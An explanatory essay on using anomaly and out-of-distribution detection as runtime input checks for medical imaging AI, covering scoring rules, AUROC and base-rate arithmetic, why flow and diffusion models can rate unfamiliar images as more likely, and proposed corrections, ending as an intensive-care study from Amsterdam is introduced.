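# Anomaly detection as a safety check on medical AI, and the difficulties that generative models bring

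## How a check on inputs works and how it is scored

Anomaly detection means learning what normal data look like and flagging whatever differs from them, without examples of every possible difference. Developers train and validate a medical AI model on a particular collection of scans, such as chest X-rays for a model that looks for pneumonia, and its test results are a poor guide to how it will perform on scans unlike those. An input check uses anomaly detection as a safety measure. It scores each incoming scan and flags the ones on which nobody should trust the model's prediction, so that a clinician can take over.

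Researchers call a scan in-distribution if it resembles the data used to train and validate the model, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that data in a way that puts the model's validated performance in doubt. Generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, complicate this check. Many detectors are generative models, but a generative model can also be the medical tool that needs checking, and a forger can use one to make a scan that looks ordinary.

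### What validation covers

Before release, developers usually test a model on scans held back from the collection that supplied its training data. The measured accuracy applies to new patients only to the extent that their scans resemble that collection. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that a safe diagnostic system should withhold its diagnosis on cases outside its validated expertise, which covers only the kind of data on which someone has measured its performance.

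Medical models have failed on inputs unlike their training data. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists a pneumonia detector that generalised poorly from one recording site to others, and a melanoma recogniser whose output shifted with surgical markings on the skin. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) cites work on bowel polyps in which a change of medical centre or lighting significantly lowered detection rates, even though the developers had trained for generalisation.

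More testing before release would help, but every new test set is expensive to collect and label, and none will contain every unusual input that a hospital produces. Testers of ordinary software can often sample from a well-defined space of possible inputs, but nobody has defined that space for medical images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that defining it would be as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly.

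### From score to referral

Engineers in aviation and spaceflight also build systems with too many possible states to test in advance, so they use runtime verification, which means checking the system while it runs. An instrument measures the system's behaviour, a monitor compares the measurement with a criterion, and the result can trigger an alert or a fallback. An input check applies this method to a medical model, so that verification continues after release, during daily use.

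The mechanism is short enough to write down. For an input x the detector computes a suspicion score s(x), and the developers choose a threshold τ. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the rule as

G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and G(x) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means a flag. What happens after a flag is up to the hospital. In the workflow that Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, describe, the system either accepts the prediction or refers the case to a person. A developer could add a second, lower threshold, so that scans with middling scores go through with a warning. Lowering τ catches more unsuitable scans and also interrupts more ordinary ones, and no setting of it escapes that trade.

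A check of this kind can use information other than the image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies aircraft landing, where a model has to find the runway in a camera picture. It distinguishes monitors that check the declared operating conditions, monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, and monitors that look for signs of a wrong prediction. A hospital could easily check declared conditions, because software can read the patient's age, the body part and the view from the information stored with a scan, and reject a side view before any detector runs. Scans that pass this check are harder to screen.

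The monitor is also software and needs testing. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues consider this easier than testing the medical model, since a monitor gives only a yes or a no and developers can try it on artificially altered images. They are right up to a point, but catching artificial blur does not prove that a monitor can catch an unfamiliar disease, and the medical evidence suggests that monitors able to do the first cannot be assumed to do the second.

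### What makes an input unsuitable

Cao and colleagues sort unsuitable inputs by what went wrong before they reached the model. Their running example is a classifier that checks frontal chest X-rays for ten conditions.

- An input may be unrelated to the task, such as an X-ray of a wrist.
- It may show the right body part but be wrongly prepared: blurred, poor in contrast, or taken from the side when the model was built for frontal views.
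- It may be a perfectly good frontal chest X-ray of a condition that selection bias kept out of the training data. In the benchmark one such condition is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall.

The benchmark covered frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and stained tissue slides. To keep the test realistic, Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on some types of unsuitable image and tested it on others. On X-rays and retinal photographs, many methods were adequate at detecting unrelated and wrongly prepared images. On chest X-rays showing conditions absent from the training data, no method did significantly better than random guessing. This failure matters more than the successes, because a radiographer would also notice a wrist X-ray submitted as a chest X-ray, but nobody at the scanner would have a reason to stop a correctly taken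 X-ray of an unfamiliar condition. Researchers call grossly mismatched inputs far-OOD and subtly mismatched ones near-OOD.

Shifts also differ in what has changed between development and use. Under covariate shift, the images change but the link between image and diagnosis stays the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or adopts another protocol. Under semantic shift, the correct diagnosis is missing from the model's list of labels, as with a new disease. Under concept shift, the images stay the same but their meaning changes, as when doctors change the definition of a disease so that a scan that used to count as healthy now counts as diseased.

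A check that uses only inputs can, in principle, detect covariate shift. It can detect a new disease only if the disease alters the image in a way that changes the detector's score. It cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between image and diagnosis, because the scans look the same as before. A hospital would have to compare the model's predictions with later diagnoses to detect such a change.

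A check also need not flag every visible difference. Hong and colleagues would reject a scan of the wrong organ, but they want models to tolerate slight covariate shift rather than have a check reject scans with it. They therefore excuse a detector for brain haemorrhages on head CT that missed low-level noise and left-to-right flips. This is reasonable for noise but seems too lenient for flips, because a flipped head scan puts the bleeding on the wrong side of the brain, however well the model outlines it.

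### Unusual, ill or wrong

Three questions run together easily in this field. Is the input unusual? Is the patient ill? Is the model wrong?

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs can flag a case that the model gets right and pass one that it gets wrong. If developers trained and validated a pneumonia model on adults, the detector would flag a healthy seven-year-old's chest X-ray as unusual, although the model would be correct if it reported no pneumonia. The detector would pass an ordinary X-ray of an adult with faint pneumonia, even if the model missed the disease.

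The terminology can be confusing. As Hong and colleagues point out, medical imaging researchers mostly use "anomaly detection" to mean finding disease by how a person's scan differs from healthy scans. That is a diagnostic task, whereas OOD detection supports a model that does some other task. The techniques overlap because both kinds of detector learn what is normal, but "normal" means healthy patients in disease detection and the model's own training data, including sick patients, in OOD detection. Failure detection, a third term, means flagging cases where the model's output is wrong, whether or not the input is unusual.

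Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that safety requires detecting failures, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right. Retraining a model changes its scope, even if the training data stay the same. A model can be right on an input outside its training distribution and wrong on one inside it.

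Guérin and colleagues ran their experiments on small everyday photographs, not scans. In one illustration, a classifier got 93.7% of the original pictures right, 80.4% when the brightness was doubled, and 37.9% when it was quadrupled. The brightness at which these pictures count as out-of-distribution is arbitrary, and a detector that rejects everything at double brightness discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they could do because they knew which pictures they had added or altered. Across 54 combinations of test data and network, it often missed the classifier's errors. Even when the added pictures showed entirely new kinds of object, the easiest case for such a detector, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests.

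The percentages are specific to those photographs, but the same reasoning applies in medicine. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as wrong. This is simple for a classifier with one right answer, but a segmentation model, which outlines an organ or lesion by labelling each pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan), is nearly always slightly wrong. Researchers measure the overlap between its outline and an expert's with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and must choose a score below which an outline counts as a failure.

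### Where the score comes from

Most detectors belong to one of five families. Output-confidence methods treat an input as suspicious when the classifier assigns a low probability to its top answer. Feature-distance methods measure how far the network's internal values for an input, usually those computed just before its answer, lie from those of the training images. Likelihood methods use a generative model to assign a probability density to the input and flag low values. One such model is the normalizing flow, whose invertible steps allow an exact calculation. However, likelihood models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Reconstruction methods have a generative model produce its closest version of the input and use the difference, called the reconstruction error, as the score. Some use a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step. Ensemble methods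 run several models trained for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unreliability.

A common choice of feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z holds the features of the new image, μ is the average over training images (often of one class) and Σ describes how the features vary and vary together. Dividing by the usual variation means that a large step along a feature that always varies counts for less than a small step along one that hardly ever does.

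*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to building detectors from classifiers at all. It notes that low confidence means only that the model cannot choose among the labels it has. A familiar kind of scan will look suspicious if it lies on the border between two known diseases, and an unfamiliar one may be confidently assigned to a known class. Feature distance has a related fault, because a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because the network had never needed to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance. For larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both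 familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. On the harder image sets, even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two, so no better measure of distance on the same features would.

The same kinds of detector do catch wrist X-rays and side views, so a hospital need not go as far as Li and colleagues, who call the whole enterprise misspecified. But their argument does explain the chest X-ray result, because a network that has learned to distinguish ten conditions need not represent an eleventh.

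Low confidence is better suited to detecting a model's mistakes, because similar probabilities for several known labels are a sensible warning of error on a familiar kind of scan. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores, including ensembles, on six collections of medical images ranging from kidney cells to retinas. None consistently beat the plain softmax score, which is the probability a classifier attaches to its chosen label. Several of the other methods had done well at OOD detection, but that did not carry over to catching errors on ordinary inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested such scores on a broader range of causes of failure, including some outside medicine, and softmax again performed best overall. Bernhardt and colleagues still regard the problem as far from solved, so outperforming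 the other scores does not make softmax reliable.

### The measures

Researchers score a check on test cases that they have already sorted into good and bad. A bad case is an unsuitable input in OOD detection and a wrong output in failure detection. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the check flags, specificity is the share of good cases that it passes, and both depend on the threshold.

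The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting the dogs among the cats, airplanes and trucks gave an AUROC of 0.537. Hong and colleagues found that the best published results for unseen skin diseases, one of the better-studied medical cases, were roughly 0.8, and lower for some diseases.

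The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated classifiers that rank their predictions identically. The confidence of one matches its accuracy, while the other's never falls below 90%, yet both have an AUROC of 0.82. This overconfidence is harmless for a check, because developers can set a higher threshold for that model, but it would badly mislead a doctor who reads "90% confident" on the screen.

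Another common figure, FPR95, is defined in two ways, so a reader has to look up which one a study uses. Some studies set the threshold so that the check catches 95% of the bad cases, and report the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Others set it so that 95% of the good cases pass, and report the share of bad cases that also pass. Bernhardt and colleagues instead use the false positive rate at 80% sensitivity.

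### Ten thousand scans

None of these measures gives the likelihood that a particular flag is right. That depends also on how common unsuitable scans are. Suppose that a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a model, that 1% of them are unsuitable, and that the check has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. (The 1% is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measured rate.)

There are 100 unsuitable scans, of which the check flags 90 and misses 10. There are 9,900 suitable ones, and it wrongly flags a tenth of them, which is 990. The staff therefore receive 1,080 flags, and 90 of these, about 8%, are right. In general, with a share p of unsuitable scans,

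share of flags that are right = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false flags from 990 to 99, so nearly half of all flags are correct. The check still misses the same 10 scans.

| Unsuitable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Unsuitable scans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
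| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 |

The bottom row shows a balanced test set because benchmarks often use one. Cao and colleagues, for example, used test sets in which half the inputs were suitable and half were not. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it poorly represents everyday clinical work. A check whose flags are correct nine times in ten on a balanced test can have eleven false alarms in every twelve flags when unsuitable scans are rare. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may well stop reading them. Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center found that false flags do occur in practice when they checked automatic outlines of the liver.

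According to Hong and colleagues, the threshold is typically set so that 95% of in-distribution cases pass. This fixes the specificity at about 95%, however good the detector is. If 100 of 10,000 scans are unsuitable, the detector will wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 suitable ones. Even if it also catches all 100 unsuitable scans, only about one flag in six will be correct.

In the original example, 8,920 scans pass the check and 10 of them are unsuitable, so passing lowers the chance that a scan is unsuitable from 1% to about 0.1%. But the model can still misdiagnose a suitable scan. Suppose it errs on 3% of the 9,900 suitable scans, which is 297 mistakes, and on all 100 unsuitable ones. A perfect detector of unsuitable inputs, with no false flags and no misses, would stop 100 of the 397 mistakes, about a quarter, and the other 297 would reach the clinician without a warning.

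## Image models that give unfamiliar pictures a higher probability

Likelihood methods rest on the simplest argument of the five families of detector. If a generative model trained on the same images as the medical model gives a new scan a low density, the medical model was trained on few scans like it. Christopher Bishop proposed the method in 1994. It needs no diagnostic labels or examples of unsuitable scans, but for years nobody could fit a good enough density to complex data such as images. Once researchers could, they found that the models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

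### Photographs and house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known case of a model giving unfamiliar pictures a higher probability in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (pictures of house numbers). Images in both collections have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. They repeated the test in black and white, training a model on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and testing it on handwritten digits (MNIST).

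The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Its training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

The gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension adds up to some 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, so the flow gave a typical picture of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, not just the scores of a few odd pictures. The flow was a reasonable model by the usual standards. It generated good samples, and it scored 3.46 bits per dimension on new photographs, close to the 3.35 of the full-sized published version.

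The effect also appeared in a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference, and the familiar images never had the higher probability at any point in training. However, a flow trained on house numbers does not give photographs a higher probability than house numbers.

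When a model gives unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, a check that flags low likelihoods does worse than chance. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for a Glow model trained on photographs and tested on house numbers. This means that a randomly chosen house number got a lower likelihood than a randomly chosen photograph only about one time in twelve. Flagging high likelihoods instead would work for this pair of datasets but fail for others. The same model gave random noise a very low likelihood and separated it perfectly from photographs (AUROC 1.000), so the reversed check would miss the noise.

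### How a flow computes a likelihood

A normalizing flow is a function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers and has an exact inverse. Training shapes f so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, in which every number varies independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

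The first term measures how plausible z is under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. If x is a single number and f doubles it, an interval of width 0.1 in x becomes an interval of width 0.2 in z. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density must be twice as high in x as in z. When x has 3,072 numbers, the determinant gives this factor.

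Computing such a determinant for an arbitrary function would take far too long, so Glow builds f from layers that make it easy. Each layer splits its input in half and copies one half unchanged. Neural networks use the copied half to compute a scale and a shift for every number in the other half, and the layer applies them. The output still contains the copied half, so the model can recompute the same scales and shifts and undo them. The log-determinant of the layer is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Between layers, the model mixes its channels so that every number eventually changes. To generate a picture, the model draws z from the Gaussian and runs the layers backwards.

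Nalisnick and colleagues used the formula to look for the source of the error. The first term was roughly as it should be, slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, but the volume term was much higher for house numbers and outweighed it. The volume term cannot be the whole explanation, though, because they also trained a version of Glow whose layers only shift and never scale, which makes that term the same for every image, and it still gave house numbers a higher probability.

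### Why plain pictures score well

For this constant-volume flow they could work out why. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around the average image x₀, which is nearly the same for photographs and house numbers. The expected difference in log-likelihood between house numbers (q) and photographs (p*) is then about

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where Σ describes how widely each collection spreads around x₀ and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density there. The curvature is negative, since the density falls away from the centre, so the collection with the smaller spread gets the higher likelihood. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colours are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs. House numbers therefore win whatever weights the flow has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside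 of" CIFAR-10.

They admit that the approximation is crude, and it covers only this simplified flow. But it implies that fading a picture towards mid-grey, which reduces its spread, should raise its likelihood. This held in the ordinary version of the flow for both photographs and house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension on the photograph model. A washed-out X-ray is among the wrongly prepared inputs that Cao and colleagues would want a check to catch, but a check based on likelihood may well score it as more normal than a good one.

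Serrà and colleagues used the size of an image file after lossless compression, for example as a PNG, as a general measure of how plain the image is. They averaged pictures of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each picture was a single colour, and the likelihood rose steadily. Across their twelve collections of images, the correlation between file size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on photographs. They remark that replacing the likelihood with the file size would give almost the same ranking. On this evidence, we can't assume that a detector trained on medical scans performs better than a PNG compressor.

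*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the problem to flows learning local correlations between pixels and general-purpose ways of turning an image into z, neither of which is specific to the training images. This fits with the file sizes. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in nearly every picture, so a model that relies on this will assign a high density to any smooth image, whether it shows a horse, a house number or a blank wall.

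### Dense regions that hold almost nothing

Another explanation starts from the geometry of many dimensions. Suppose that an image consists of 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Its log density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖².

At the origin, where every number is zero, the last term is zero. In a typical draw, the squared numbers average about 1, so ‖x‖² is about 3,072 and the last term is about −1,536. The density at the origin is therefore about e¹⁵³⁶ (roughly 10⁶⁶⁷) times the density at a typical point.

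Yet draws almost never fall near the origin. Nearly all of them lie at a distance close to √3,072, or about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. This thin shell is the distribution's typical set, the points whose log density is close to the average. A ball of half that radius has only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the full ball's volume, so it holds almost no probability despite its much higher density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that in image models, too, the typical set may not coincide with the region of high density. Of the pictures they tested on their clothing model, an all-black one had the highest density, but the model never generated one. The photograph model never generated anything that looked like a house number either. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis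 of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the observation that the two may not coincide.

The remedy is to flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. For a batch of M images, the test computes

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images, and flags the batch if the result exceeds a limit ε. To set ε, the developers repeatedly draw batches from held-out images of the familiar kind and choose a limit that nearly all of them pass. In the Gaussian example a single point at the origin would score 1,536, while the scores of ordinary draws stay within about a hundred, so the test catches it at once.

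In experiments the typicality test solved several of the hard cases, but its success on a given pair of image collections varied drastically from one generative model to another. It also passes any unfamiliar image whose likelihood happens to be average. The test works better when it averages over a batch of images, but hospital patients arrive one at a time, and a batch of their scans would seldom be all suitable or all unsuitable. In a comparison in *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) found that the test reached an AUROC of 0.714 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 0.558 for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, and 0.469 for faces, which is a little worse than guessing.

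### The same patients in other units

The density a model assigns to a picture depends as much on how the picture is represented in numbers as on what it shows. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) criticize both plain likelihood and typicality for assuming that density is a property of the thing in the picture.

For example, suppose that the lesions in a training set have diameters spread evenly between 1 and 10 millimetres. Every diameter in that range has the same probability density, so none is unusual. If volume is recorded instead, a small change in diameter changes the volume of a 10-millimetre lesion a hundred times as much as that of a 1-millimetre lesion. The largest lesions are therefore spread over a wider range of values, and their density is a hundred times lower than that of the smallest. A threshold on density would now flag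 the largest lesions, although the patients are the same and the two measurements carry the same information.

Le Lan and Dinh give an extreme example of this. They replace x with u = F(x), where F is the cumulative distribution function of x, which gives the share of cases below any value. The slope of F is the density p(x), so by the change-of-variables formula the density of u is p(x)/p(x) = 1 for every case. The same method works for images if the numbers are transformed one at a time, each according to its distribution given the ones before it. A likelihood threshold can then no longer distinguish one case from another, and the typicality test fails as well, because every log density equals the average.

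They prove two stronger results. First, for almost any ranking of the images, there is a reversible way of recording them whose density reproduces that ranking. Second, one can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal image while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even a flow that maps its training data perfectly onto a Gaussian does not guarantee that abnormal images land in the Gaussian's sparse parts.

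One could object that nobody stores X-rays in such contrived coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh grant that engineers rarely tamper with inputs on purpose. They point out, however, that ordinary pixel values already result from sensor tuning, processing and resizing, and that nobody chose these steps with anomaly detection in mind. The objection does limit what follows from the proof. It shows that even a perfect density model comes with no guarantee, but not that pixel densities fail on any particular kind of scan, so each use needs its own evidence.

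A change of coordinates does not affect a score that divides an image's density under the training distribution by its density under some background distribution, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. But someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what the unsuitable images will look like.

### No detector for every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a detector must rely on some assumption about the unsuitable images. Every score of the kind they consider reduces an image to one number. If this number has the same distribution for unsuitable images as for suitable ones, the detector flags both equally often and does no better than chance. They show that such a set of unsuitable images exists for essentially any score,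 even if the developers know the true distribution of the training data exactly.

In the Gaussian example, the log density depends only on a point's distance from the origin. A fault could replace the first number with that distance and set the other 3,071 to zero. A person would spot this immediately, but the log densities would not change, so a threshold that flags 5% of good images would also flag only 5% of the faulty ones. A score that counted zeros would catch all of these faulty images, but it would miss other kinds of fault.

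The theorem rules out the claim that a detector catches out-of-distribution inputs in general, but a detector can still work well against a stated list of alternatives. If the developers can correctly specify the distribution of unsuitable images, a likelihood ratio is the most powerful test. A radiology department can write down much of such a list, including other body parts, side views, motion blur and metal implants, but an unknown disease is harder to include. A buyer who reads that a detector catches out-of-distribution inputs in general should ask which ones the maker tested.

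Zhang and colleagues disagree with the typical-set explanation of the house-number result. They argue that sampling from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero. On their account, a perfect model would detect house numbers perfectly, and the high density comes from estimation error. They also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary, since many other sets contain as much of the probability. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the true density is zero, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs gives every possible image, including house numbers, a positive density.

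For medical images, whether a better generative model would help probably depends on the case. A wrist X-ray is very unlikely to belong to the distribution of frontal chest X-rays, so a better model might solve the problem there. But a faint pneumothorax can look just like a healthy lung, so the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues prove that with any overlap no test is free of error, and that a badly estimated density can detect anomalies better than the true one. Better density estimation is therefore least promising for near-OOD inputs, which staff are also the least likely to catch.

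### Correcting the likelihood

If plain backgrounds and smooth textures inflate the likelihood, one remedy is to measure that effect and subtract it. In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed doing this with a likelihood ratio, which Serrà and colleagues describe. The method trains a second generative model on randomly corrupted copies of the training images. The corruption spoils the content but preserves the background statistics, so the ratio of the two models' likelihoods should reflect only the content. Developers have to tune the corruption, and both models need to capture the background equally well.

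Serrà and colleagues avoid the second model by using the compressor itself. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension, where L(x) is the compressed size of the image. A compressor works tolerably on any image, so its file size acts as the negative log-likelihood under a universal background model. A house number gets a high likelihood from the flow, but the compressor also shrinks it to very little, and S stays high. A familiar photograph should be one that the flow describes more briefly than the compressor can.

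On house numbers the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950, and on flat colours and handwritten digits from nearly 0 to 1.000. The near-OOD results are much weaker. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but for new photographs from CIFAR-10 itself it was 0.618, when it should have been 0.5. Part of the apparent gain may therefore reflect only whether an image was in the training set. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.535. Two chest X-rays taken in the same way probably compress to much the same size whichever disease they show, in which case the correction would barely change their relative scores.

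Each correction can also worsen detection in cases that the uncorrected likelihood handled well. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares the AUROCs of several corrections on a VAE trained on pictures of clothing. One of them is likelihood regret, which measures how much the likelihood of an image would rise if the model were adjusted to fit that image alone. One version of likelihood regret re-tunes the encoder, the part of the VAE that turns the image into a code. Another re-tunes only the code, which takes less compute.

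| Score | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.165 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.864 | 0.546 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Complexity correction | 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.508 | 0.490 |
| Likelihood regret, code only | 0.589 | 0.795 | 0.691 | 0.603 |
| Likelihood regret, encoder | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The likelihood ratio corrects the problem for digits but fails on house numbers. The complexity correction also works for digits, but it can no longer distinguish random noise from clothing, which is a surprising failure for a safety check. Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives reason to expect such trade-offs, although it does not predict where they will occur. The encoder version of likelihood regret performs well throughout but requires an optimisation run for every image. The version that adjusts only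 the code scores far lower on all four tests, so a good result for one implementation does not carry over to another with the same name.

The corrections also transfer poorly between models. When Javid and colleagues computed likelihoods with a diffusion model, the complexity correction averaged an AUROC of 0.576 over twelve pairs of collections, slightly below the 0.584 of the uncorrected likelihood.

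### Scores from diffusion models

A detector based on a diffusion model can avoid using the likelihood. It adds noise to a new image, uses the model to remove the noise, and takes the reconstruction error as its score. This method relies on the model restoring familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

Javid and colleagues prove that the order can flip here too. For the best possible denoiser, they split the average error on unfamiliar images, minus the average error on familiar ones, into two parts:

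difference in error = difference in how hard the images are to denoise + penalty for mismatch.

The penalty for applying what the model learned from familiar images to unfamiliar ones is never negative, but the difference in difficulty can be, and it outweighs the penalty when the unfamiliar images are simple enough. In one illustration, familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones lie on a plane halfway between. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the model outputs the average, which lies on the halfway plane. It therefore restores the unfamiliar images almost perfectly but pulls the familiar ones off their sheets, which is another form of the bias towards easy pictures.

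Their detector, DUO, adds a second signal. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly a network layer responds. In the example with the sheets, this kind of sensitivity stays high halfway between the sheets, where the model is uncertain, even when the reconstruction looks excellent. DUO standardises both signals on familiar images and takes a weighted sum. It needs no unfamiliar images for tuning, but it chooses its layer by testing which one responds when familiar images are rotated or flipped.

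DUO's AUROC averaged 0.897 over the twelve pairs, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method and 0.701 for the typicality test. On the original problem, house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs, it scored 0.986. It takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, which is fast enough for a radiology department. Some pairs scored much lower than the average. DUO scored 0.876 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, but 0.657 with the two reversed. Faces against CIFAR-100 scored 0.544, which is close to guessing.

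Results in this area also depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion-based detectors on shared models, with the same noise levels and preprocessing. DDPM-OOD, a detector based on reconstruction error, averages 0.817 in the DUO comparison. Here it averaged about 0.55, and the mean of its worst results was about 0.32, well below guessing. The two comparisons are not directly comparable because they pair different image collections. Rouzoumka and colleagues also used a single model trained on CIFAR-10 even when the familiar images were faces or house numbers, which handicaps a method that relies on restoring familiar images well. Even so, a hospital that applied this score to an off-the-shelf diffusion model would be closer to their set-up than to DUO's.

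Their own detector does not use reconstruction. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the diffusion network once, compared with 364 times for DDPM-OOD, and summarises the internal values at two of the network's layers. The score is the average squared deviation of these summary values from their mean on familiar images, with each squared deviation divided by that value's usual variance. This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how the features vary together. The detector averaged 0.887 on one type of diffusion model and 0.916 on another. The inventors of each method ran these comparisons themselves, mostly on pictures 32 pixels wide. DUO's test at higher resolution did include microscope images, but the familiar images were photographs of human faces, and laboratories do not need help with the far-OOD task of telling the two apart.

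### From pixels to features

Much of the performance of both 2026 detectors comes from values inside a network. Medical researchers have also computed likelihoods from such values, by fitting a normalizing flow to the internal features of a medical classifier instead of to the pixels of the scan. Others have applied flows to patient records, which contain no pixels, as in the intensive care study from Amsterdam.

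There are good reasons to fit a flow to a classifier's features instead of to the scan itself. The features form a much shorter list of numbers, so their density is easier to estimate, and a network trained to recognise disease may learn to ignore how smooth the background is. A flow can also fit clusters of irregular shape, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes a single oval cloud.

Theory does not guarantee that likelihoods computed on learned features will reveal anomalies either. Le Lan and Dinh extend their argument to such features, even those that contain only information relevant to the task, because one can stretch and squeeze these coordinates as freely as any others. Li and colleagues' objection to feature distances also applies. Their network's features hardly distinguished dogs from cats, so a flow fitted to those features would assign dogs a high likelihood. The information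 that separates the two animals is lost before the flow receives its input, and a more flexible density model cannot recover it. The same applies if the features lack the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar disease.

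## Flagging unusual intensive care patients in Amsterdam

An intensive care record is a table of ages, blood tests, blood pressures and breathing measurements, and developers can fit a normalizing flow to it as they would to images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) compared a flow with five other detectors on records of patients at Amsterdam University Medical Centers (Amsterdam UMC). The flow did well on these records in nearly every test.

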